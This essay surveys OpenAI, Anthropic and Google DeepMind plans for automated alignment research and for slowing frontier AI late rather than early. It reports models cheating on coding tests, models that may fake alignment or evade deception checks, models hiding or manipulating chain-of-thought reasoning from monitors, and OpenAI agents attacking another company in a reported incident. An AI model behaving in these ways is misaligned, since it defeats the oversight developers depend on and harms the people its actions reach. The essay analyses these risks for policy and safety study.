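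In May 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were more specific about how a limit might work. In *Governance of superintelligence*, they suggested that leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability at the frontier, backed by a new international organisation. They compared this organisation to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They did not make the cap depend on models being able to do alignment research, so it could begin long before then.

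About six weeks later, Sutskever and Leike announced the Superalignment team. They wrote that the world would need both new institutions for governance and a solution to alignment, but they addressed only alignment. If the team couldn't reach very high confidence in its solutions, they hoped its findings would still let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately". That could include a slowdown, but it could also mean many other things.

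Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, quoted Altman's line that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and asked Leike whether a huge automated alignment team would feed a loop of self-improvement. Leike said that it had to, since in his view such a loop also requires much better alignment. He thought a fast takeoff was reasonably likely. To keep up with it, he wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

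So he proposed speeding up alignment research as AI development got faster, and gave two reasons to think it could keep up. First, large training runs usually take months, which leaves time to use the current model for alignment research before the next one is ready. Second, he argued that if automation helped both fields equally, alignment would gain more because far fewer people work on it.

Whether that second argument works depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 50 people work on alignment and 1,000 work on making AI more capable. If automation makes everyone ten times as productive, capabilities still gets 20 times as much work as alignment. If each side instead gains 10,000 automated researchers, the totals are 10,050 and 11,000, which is nearly even. Only the second case helps alignment catch up, and it requires a company to give alignment as much of its computing power as it gives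 capabilities.

OpenAI promised alignment research a fifth of the compute it had secured at the time. Leike said the company would struggle to offer much more if it still wanted to train the most advanced models. OpenAI was therefore assuming that it would continue frontier development while the alignment team worked.

He did discuss having to wait. He said OpenAI would have to tell the public if the automated researcher was powerful enough by the deadline but the team still couldn't align it. Its next step would depend on circumstances, including whether it could "get ourselves more time somehow". He worried most about a case in which a model was probably aligned, some experts still had doubts, and each week of delay cost a billion dollars. The experts might win one week's delay, then another, while the pressure to release kept growing. He wanted to prevent this by getting much better at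 measuring alignment.

Filan pointed out that waiting could also harm safety if the delayed model was the one that could do alignment research, and Leike agreed. This is a problem for any late slowdown, because the developer has to trust the model enough to use it for research before that research has shown how far such models can be trusted.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and the company said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

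The same month, unnamed people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team had never received the promised 20%. They said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. OpenAI had also never made clear how it would calculate the share.

The promise was hard to check from the start. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike had told AXRP that this included everything the company had ordered, and SiliconANGLE said it was reportedly worth billions of dollars. But the amount was fixed, so it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more. If the total grew fivefold, the team's 20% would become 4%. OpenAI had also given itself four years to supply the computing power. If it did so at an even rate, the team would have received only about a fifth by the time the team closed.

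The team's low total is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was not keeping to the plan, since the company could have intended to provide most of the computing power later. The refused requests are better evidence, and they fit Leike's public account. Leike had told Filan that he was optimistic about getting more than 20% if the team found a good use for it. He later left for Anthropic, where he said he would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

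The episode is also relevant to slowdown plans, which would require a company to limit its most valuable work for months or years in favour of alignment. OpenAI had made a much smaller promise, with a published figure, and by these accounts its alignment researchers were short of computing power within a year.

### A stopping rule for self-improving AI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities, includes something closer to a late slowdown. Once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

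The April 2025 version of the framework applies this to AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be OpenAI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. At that level, the company would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

This rule makes a stop depend on research ability, but it could take effect very late. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace. By comparison, Redwood Research's hypothetical developer would stop scaling aggressively at a threefold speed-up. The framework also treats a research agent better than human scientists as a sign of the Critical level. That sign could appear earlier, but OpenAI would have to recognise it when it did.

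OpenAI's rule also has a different purpose. It requires a halt until there are safeguards, but includes no plan for the models to work on alignment during the halt.

### The two ideas come together

In October 2025, OpenAI set a new target date for the automated researcher. It wanted a system that could conduct research on its own by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. It planned to build an "automated research intern" first, by September 2026.

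Days later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the possibility of a late slowdown, at about the same stage. It said that research on safety and alignment could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as the field neared AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own more capable successors. OpenAI made no commitment of its own to slow down, and it did not discuss AI systems doing the alignment research. The only firm statement in the passage was that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it.

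In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the company's researchers would need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment. They also wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when alignment, safety or society needed time to catch up. They expected AI research by AI systems to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

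OpenAI had softened its target for 2028, saying that AI systems "may" by then be doing a significant fraction of its research in tandem with people. The Decoder read this as a retreat from full autonomy. But in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) restored part of the earlier wording and reported strong progress towards "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". It described a system that works under human supervision, and said that OpenAI had already reached the intern stage by its own measurements. On Leike's 2023 schedule, the automated researcher would have been mostly finished about twenty months before March 2028.

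One reason OpenAI gave for building the researcher was that it could also do safety and alignment research. OpenAI added that this did not make rapid self-improvement a goal worth pursuing. The company said it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and could not assume that alignment would keep pace. It said it would slow or stop developing any system it could not make safe enough.

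That commitment depends on OpenAI finding an unacceptable risk, regardless of what research the system can do. The same is true of the restrictions OpenAI placed on its own work in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed the added urgency to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and to signs that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities.

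Pachocki joined the two ideas most directly in *An Alien Mind*, published the same day as the September post. He described two main ways to manage self-improving AI and recommended doing both. Developers can steer it so that alignment and monitoring grow stronger along with the AI and people stay involved. They can also coordinate to slow down until they have enough confidence in those measures.

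Pachocki wants developers to direct their increasingly automated research towards new alignment methods. He thinks the best methods have usually come from general progress in AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback was central to building the first AI assistants, and better reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the steps it writes out while working on a problem. If he is right, slowing down too early could also delay the alignment discoveries that the slowdown was meant to allow time for.

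Monitoring of this kind has become OpenAI's main way to check whether its alignment methods work, but Pachocki reported that the company can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. He therefore expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. The validation part of the 2023 plan would then determine how fast everything else could proceed.

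Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". The research intern had just arrived, and OpenAI's target for the automated researcher was eighteen months away, so his slowdown would come at about the same time as a late slowdown. But his reason was different, and if monitoring failed sooner, his argument would call for slowing down sooner, even if the models were still poor alignment researchers.

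Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found part of the essay circular. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other dangerous AI, yet he also wants developers to slow down. These positions conflict if one company slows down alone, because its rivals' systems would keep improving, but they fit together better if every developer slows down, because the threat would then grow more slowly too. Much of the essay therefore depends on coordination, and Pachocki wants governments to make safety standards like OpenAI's and Anthropic's mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

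Until such standards exist, Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. He still directs the company's research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, though he doubts that researchers as a group should be greatly accelerating the field. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki did not propose a slower rate or a date for slowing down, and the March 2028 target stayed in place.

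## What have Anthropic and Google DeepMind said about automated alignment research and slowing down?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote about halting AI progress before it wrote much about automating alignment research. In March 2023, four months before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described what the company would do in three scenarios, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be:

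- In the *optimistic* scenario, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient. Anthropic would help bring the benefits of AI sooner, and might turn to problems such as shifts of power between countries.
- In the *intermediate* scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them to other developers.
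- In the *pessimistic* scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic would collect evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

Anthropic added a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the right response might be to put everyone's effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. The halt would happen because alignment had proved very hard, and it could come at any level of AI ability. Anthropic didn't say who would do the research. Elsewhere in the text, it noted that more honest models can assist with alignment research and that people will need AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, but it didn't connect either point to the halt.

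Anthropic expected to have trouble recognising the pessimistic scenarios. A model that passes even very hard tests for deception could be aligned, or it could be clever enough to pretend to be. Anthropic thought these would be nearly impossible to tell apart without interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and very difficult even with it. It therefore said people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't.

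*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds the company to that statement. It argues that Anthropic gave early investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that it described as doing so. Anthropic's text partly answers this criticism, arguing that the most serious problems may appear only in near-human-level systems, so safety researchers need access to the largest models. But this argument applies to every new generation of models and doesn't indicate when a cautious developer should stop building the next one.

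### A pause for missing safeguards

The 2023 text also said Anthropic would publicly commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The company made those commitments that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter security and safeguards at each higher level. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, summarised the central rule in *The Checklist* (2024). The company tests how dangerous a model could be without safeguards. If it can't show that its safeguards deal with the danger, it pauses deployment, further scaling or both.

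The trigger is therefore a model whose dangers exceed the company's protections. Skill at alignment research would not trigger a pause as long as Anthropic could keep the model secure and harmless, but the ability to help someone make a biological weapon might, even if the model was useless at research. This trigger is closer to one based on research ability at ASL-4, which in Bowman's rough description covers near-human-level autonomy as well as catastrophic misuse. A model with that much autonomy could probably do a good deal of research.

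The pause would last until Anthropic had developed adequate safeguards, with no guarantee of how long that would take. Models might help develop them, but the rule would apply whether or not they did.

Bowman proposed a test for such policies, which he named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A well-written policy should make another developer that adopts it behave safely, or at least make any failure very visible, even if the person in charge thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense.

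### Making the AI do the homework

The scaling policy binds the company, but *The Checklist* gives Bowman's own view of what Anthropic or a developer in a similar position would need to do. He wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most people there would disagree with at least a few major points.

He divided the future into three chapters. The second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when the best models start to qualify as *transformative AI*, which he defined roughly as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. His definition covers much more work than Carlsmith's alignment MVP but doesn't require top experts' performance. In this chapter, people can still loosely follow what the models are doing. The models greatly speed up both capabilities and safety research, though not yet enough to cause an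 intelligence explosion.

Most of the essay concerns the preparations that Anthropic should make before then. The main ones are:

1. Align the first transformative models well enough to get a lot of useful work out of them. Some risk of misalignment is tolerable, because people won't yet trust them with the highest-stakes decisions.
2. Build safeguards outside the model that prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Researchers would test these with deliberately misaligned models, much as OpenAI planned to test its own methods.
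3. Secure the models against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states.
4. Prepare *safety cases*, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances, and find trusted outsiders who can judge them.

Bowman thought a developer might manage with an assistant that was used only in-house, as Leike had planned, and heavily monitored by experts, but that this would be a very delicate position. He wanted alignment methods that would also work for models Anthropic could release widely, partly to keep the company commercially viable.

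The homework is to align substantially superhuman AI. Bowman wrote that by the end of the second chapter, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core challenges of alignment, or reached an almost equally difficult goal such as corrigibility. He expected human-level automated researchers to do most of this work, while people still understood it well enough to judge its progress. His list has no items for the third chapter, when models are broadly superhuman. By then AI would be better than people at any remaining research, and he hoped that legitimate public institutions would make the largest decisions.

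The plan therefore depends on how long the second chapter lasts, and Bowman didn't propose to lengthen it. He thought that transformative AI might lead to substantially superhuman systems within a few months or years, and warned that the chapter could end abruptly. Staying close to the frontier was perhaps his top priority for the preparation period, subject to the scaling policy's safety constraints. He presented a pause as something to prepare for in case making superhuman systems safe proves extremely difficult. He thought planning for the expense might determine whether a long pause ruined the company or only damaged it.

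Bowman also expected the policy's tests to become harder to use. Before the second chapter, Anthropic could build a margin into its tests so that they gave a warning well before a model became dangerous. Once AI sped up research, every notable advance might require new tests, and models might recognise a test and influence the result. The company would therefore find it hardest to tell whether it should pause when its models became good at alignment research.

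Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the comments that the default plan should include a delay, perhaps of at least five years, between full transformative AI and wildly superhuman AI. He thought Bowman hadn't named a concrete way to solve alignment perfectly, and that the few plausible ways would probably fail. He also worried that if developers solved alignment and left the rest to the government, the government might build wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

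Greenblatt's own goal was AI that could replace top human experts and that people could trust on important questions even when they couldn't check its answers. He wanted developers to have more than three years after reaching that goal before competition forced them to build anything substantially smarter. Before reaching it, they could use huge amounts of AI labour to gain time, for example by finding better ways to monitor data centres and verify international agreements. This slowdown would come late, and developers would use the models to make it easier to enforce as well as to do alignment research.

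He also wanted Anthropic to be protected against the most capable state attackers earlier than Bowman did, by the time AI made capability research more than five times as productive. A developer that plans to use up its lead on safety work needs this protection because a rival that stole its model could immediately erase much of that lead.

### Getting the first automated researcher right

In *Putting up Bumpers* (April 2025), on Anthropic's alignment blog, Bowman returned to the first preparation on his list. He was again giving his own opinions, but he said the approach had already motivated major parts of the company's safety research. He argued that understanding alignment thoroughly could easily take many years, and that with little regulation and strong competition, developers couldn't count on being able to wait that long before using human-level AI for research.

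He proposed trial and error with many independent checks, like the bumpers on a bowling lane. Developers would train a model and audit it at several stages, including by examining its internals and tempting it to misbehave. If a check found signs of misalignment, they would look for the likely cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once a model passed every check, they would start using it and keep monitoring it. Anthropic had done something similar with Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed the model cheating on coding tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed this.

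The method's main weakness is that repeated attempts select for models that pass the checks, whether or not they are aligned. Suppose the checks always pass an aligned model and pass a misaligned one 1% of the time. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, a model that passes is about as likely to be misaligned as aligned. The developer would then need about 50 attempts, on average, to get a pass, so a long run of failures is a reason to distrust a model that finally passes. Bowman thought it plausible that excellent versions of all his checks could stay reliable over thousands of attempts. With only two or three checks, an unlucky developer might be fooled after a handful of attempts.

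He acknowledged that aligning a human-level model this way could still be enormously slow and expensive. In that case, competition and regulation would have to allow developers as much time as they needed. Developers would need this time before they could rely on models for alignment research, so people would have to do much of the work themselves. Greenblatt's delay would come later, once models could do the research.

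Bowman shared Filan's worry that delaying models could also leave developers without those models' help. He expected his checks to become less reliable once models were substantially superhuman at reasoning, and he was counting on automated researchers to find better methods by then.

### The end of the pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

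A company without a lead has none to "burn", in Carlsmith's terms, by slowing down. But the new condition looks weak by Bowman's LeCun test, because a manager who thought the risks were nonsense could always decide that the lead was too small.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives the company's reasons for not stopping alone. They argued that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. A slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

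They thought the world should nevertheless have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. They expected Anthropic to take part if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the inspections and trust needed for past arms-control treaties took decades to build. A credible pause would also need an agreed trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge whether each had been met. Anthropic proposed none of these, so it left open whether models' research ability should be the trigger.

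The extra time would be for alignment research, whether people or AI did it. Favaro and Clark separately discussed AI doing the research, when they imagined AI systems that build their own successors. Such systems might be aligned and skilled enough to find solutions people had missed, or wise enough to stop if they found none. Alternatively, the occasional misalignment in today's systems could grow with each generation until people lost control. They said this was among the things they were least certain about, although Anthropic had already run an experiment in which Claude agents did alignment research on a problem people chose.

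Several critics doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, said that the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", and linked the post to its expected stock market listing. Outlook Business, which reported his comment, also quoted David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, who accused Anthropic of warning about the end of humanity and then racing ahead. Their claims about motive are hard to check because, until a verification system exists, Anthropic can keep its word without slowing down.

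Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic had not shown how much recent progress came from AI improving AI, and how much from extra computing power, more data and human research. Using self-improvement as the reason for slowing down would require measuring its contribution.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the researchers who tested iterated amplification in 2018, asked for a slowdown much more directly in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over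 the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this.
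3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

The essay is Amodei's own, but it made the first step a company commitment. The other two depend on people outside Anthropic.

Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little use for the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models, by contrast, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk.

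This argument for slowing late treats the models as something for researchers to study. A model can teach people a lot about deception without being able to plan a research programme. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says Amodei wanted to use the time to improve alignment, interpretability, testing and companies' operations. Automated researchers could contribute to all of these, but his argument for more time doesn't depend on them. He mentions AI doing AI research mainly as a cause of the danger.

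A slowdown of a year or two would also outlast the American lead over China. When Amodei returned to the subject in November, he said American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to the news site behind Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An agreement among democratic countries alone could therefore allow the full slowdown only if that lead grew. In September he had backed limits on chip exports and better protection against theft and copying of models, which might help it grow.

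The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the September proposal, but governments were less receptive. Alberto Romero reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development.

### Two weeks for alignment first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believed that people can build it safely. But he wanted developers to slow down enough to get through what he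 called the most treacherous part of the journey.

As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a speed limit in the form of a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, which gives people time to study the model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker says that safety work is exempt from the waiting period, which fits the pledge's wording because the pledge restricts only capability research.

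Anthropic's newest model can therefore work on alignment for two weeks before it works on capabilities. This rule is closer to a late slowdown than any of the company's earlier policies, because it delays a capable model's use for capability research while allowing its use for alignment research. But the effect is small, because older models can continue capability research during the two weeks, and Anthropic hasn't promised to spend that time on automated alignment research.

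Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic itself has offered 14, a shortfall that Michael Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, citing Reuters. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop, but now thought 85 km/h was a fairer figure than 50.

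Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of self-improvement and the most dangerous level of AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the shorter end of Amodei's "extra year or two". Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because the older models keep working.

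In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project questioned whether even a year or two would be enough. He wrote that making the risk very small would take many years, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an agreement. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how much alignment research people and AI systems can complete in a year.

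Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, criticized Amodei from the other side, arguing that he discussed aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Le Pogam also thought that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out competitors.

### Google DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind has said less about pace. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company described technical measures against misuse and misalignment. They wanted methods that developers could quickly add to how they already train models, including scalable oversight, which was also part of OpenAI's plan.

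Shah and colleagues thought AI might automate enough research to speed up progress sharply, leaving little time to notice and fix new problems. AI might then have to do more of the safety work too. Developers could adapt their approach to build a system that does safety research, they said, but that wasn't its main aim. Like Leike in 2023, they looked for faster safety research, and they did not make a slowdown part of their approach.

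Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, according to Romero. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

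## Why slow late rather than early?

Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been of little use, a view some people already held at the time. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over the following months, people who agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic publicly debated whether this was the right time to stop.

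### The pause debate of 2023

Supporters of an *unconditional* pause wanted an immediate limit, such as a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. Supporters of a *conditional* pause wanted developers to continue until a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, then stop until they could show that the danger would not arise. One possible test measured whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A developer might have to stop once its model could do 80% of the component tasks 80% of the time. Company scaling policies such as Anthropic's followed a similar pattern.

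Supporters of a conditional pause gave four main reasons for waiting:

1. Safety researchers would have stronger models to work with during the pause, and many alignment experiments need them.
2. Clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop, so the pause might last longer.
3. People would learn from using AI in the meantime, which helps especially with preventing misuse.
4. A future limit asks nobody to give up anything they already do, so more people would accept it.

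Only the first reason concerns alignment research, and it treats the models mainly as something to study, as Amodei later did. The trigger for the pause was also a dangerous ability, so a model that was useless at alignment research could still set it off. These arguments support waiting, but not specifically until models can do alignment research.

People who wanted to stop immediately answered that a simple rule is easier to explain and harder to game, and that developers who wait for a test result may stop too late. Supporters of a conditional pause proposed setting the threshold low enough to leave a wide safety margin. But a lower threshold means an earlier pause, and if it is low enough, developers will stop before their models are much use to alignment researchers.

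Even some supporters of a conditional pause thought that a permanent worldwide stop might be the best outcome, perhaps with one closely supervised government project still trying to build safe AGI. They preferred a later pause partly because they didn't think a permanent stop was politically realistic.

Other people opposed any pause, arguing that alignment researchers need good models to experiment on. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Opponents of a pause thought much of this work had turned out to be useless or misleading, and they expected progress to stall again during a pause. This overstates how much a pause would hold back research, since a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study. Critics of the argument replied that the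 early theorists may have failed because alignment is hard, and that their failure doesn't show that newer methods work. Training a chatbot to behave politely, for example, may not change its goals.

A pause could also end in a sudden jump. Chips and algorithms can keep improving while nobody trains a larger model, and developers can then use all the improvements at once. Writers on AI call this an *overhang*. Carlsmith cites a rate at which algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. If that continued through a year-long pause, developers would resume with the equivalent of 2.8 times as much computing power, before counting any new chips. A late pause doesn't avoid this problem, and could make it worse if the rules don't also restrict algorithm research, because AI systems may by then be speeding up that research.

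Supporters of an early pause objected that they wanted a stopgap until countries agreed on lasting rules, and that hardly anyone wanted to stop for a while and then carry on as before. Arms-control and climate treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for clear danger before they start talking may run out of time. If governments are going to enforce a late slowdown, they also need to start preparing long before models can do alignment research.

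Opponents doubted that powerful countries would ever give up such a useful technology. Supporters pointed to the bans on human cloning and on chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. These are weak precedents, because neither technology was likely to give a country much military advantage.

Christiano was by then encouraging AI companies to adopt scaling policies. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him what a good future with AGI would look like. Christiano expected AI development to take only years unless developers coordinated, but thought people would want to take generations to decide whether to hand the future over to machines. He wanted to separate the two processes, so he thought developers should build only AI that people can use without first making that decision. This condition applies at any stage of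 development, and a model's skill at research would not satisfy it.

### Spending a limited amount of delay

The case for slowing late is much stronger if we also assume that the total amount of slowdown is limited. A company may be able to slow for only a few months before it loses its lead, and voters may tolerate a burdensome restriction for only a year or two. Any slowdown should then come when each month of it improves safety the most.

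Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, applied this reasoning to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that with a healthy lead over China, the United States could use some of that lead for alignment work during an intelligence explosion, while a lead of a month or two would leave very little room to do so. He therefore wanted the United States to protect its lead until the explosion began.

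How much a month of delay helps depends on how fast research is moving. Patel paraphrased the researcher Carl Shulman as expecting "basically a thousand years" of intellectual or social progress in about a month of an intelligence explosion. If alignment research kept up with that pace, one extra month would produce more progress than human researchers could make in any feasible pause. The remark is about the speed of progress, however, not about when to slow down.

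A more modest example shows how the argument works. The numbers are invented. Suppose the world can afford 12 months of slowdown:

- If people do the research at their usual speed, they get 12 months of alignment progress.
- If AI systems make all of the research ten times faster, the same 12 months produce 120 months of progress.
- If AI systems make four-fifths of the work ten times faster but cannot speed up the remaining fifth, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6 times. Researchers get about 43 months of progress.

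The remaining fifth might consist of long training runs, experiments that have to run for a fixed time, or people checking results. Even if machines did the other four-fifths instantly, 12 months would produce at most 60 months of progress. If half of the work could not be sped up, a tenfold speed-up of the other half would give only about 22 months.

In each case, a late slowdown still yields more research than an early one, from less than twice as much to ten times as much. But the example counts months of research and assumes that each is equally useful. Ten times as many experiments won't make AI ten times safer if the models choose unimportant questions or report their results dishonestly. The example also assumes that capability research slows down. If the same AI systems keep making capability research ten times faster, alignment researchers may have more work left at the end of the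 year than at the start.

### Reasons not to save it all for later

**The total time available for slowing down may not be fixed.** Slowing down now could make it easier to slow down later. Inspectors would gain experience, governments would pass laws they could later tighten, and rival developers would learn whether they could trust one another. If a three-month pause today made a later pause of 15 months possible instead of 12, the total would rise from 12 months to 18.

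Pausing early could also make a later pause harder to achieve. In his paper on timing, Bostrom warns that people may decide a premature pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Even unheeded calls for a pause can do damage, because people who warn of a danger that doesn't appear lose credibility. Supporters of a conditional pause also expected people to become more willing to stop as evidence of danger grew, even if they had never practiced pausing. These are all guesses about politics, and nobody has tried an industry-wide pause that could test them.

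**People may not keep a promise to slow down later.** A model good enough to do alignment research will probably also be very valuable, so its developer will have more reason to keep going than when it made the promise. Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards lasted from September 2023 to February 2026.

In the worked example, a late slowdown is worth 43 months of research and an early one is worth 12, so waiting gives more research on average if the chance of actually slowing down later is above 12 ÷ 43, or about 28%. If half of the work cannot go faster, that chance has to be at least 55%. These thresholds assume that the early slowdown is certain to happen, which favours slowing early, but they also count only the research. A developer that breaks its promise to slow down later loses the research and also goes through the most dangerous period at full speed, so a cautious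 person would want a higher chance than these.

Splitting the budget into a three-month pause now and a nine-month pause later would give about 35 months of research in the example, compared with 43 for saving all twelve months. Someone who doubts the promise to pause later might accept losing eight months of research as insurance, especially if the early pause also builds institutions that make the later one more likely.

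**The useful period may pass before anyone acts.** Developers have to notice that their models can do alignment research, agree to slow down now, and get the rules working. Suppose this takes three months and AI is making capability research ten times faster. By then, capability research will have made 30 months of progress at the old pace, and models may already be too dangerous to use as planned. At the speed Patel attributes to Shulman, a one-week delay would allow more than 200 years' worth of progress.

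Carlsmith has the same worry about his "sweet spot". He also thinks capability restraint should be available whenever people need it, which is a reason not to save all of it for one moment.

### Bostrom's reason for waiting

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by considering a different limit on delay. In his model, each month of waiting does harm because people continue to die of disease and old age. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

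In Bostrom's go/no-go model, launching superintelligence now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it unless the risk is above 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that people would live 1,400 years after a successful launch. Bostrom calculates that if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 he assumes people have left, the threshold would fall to 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

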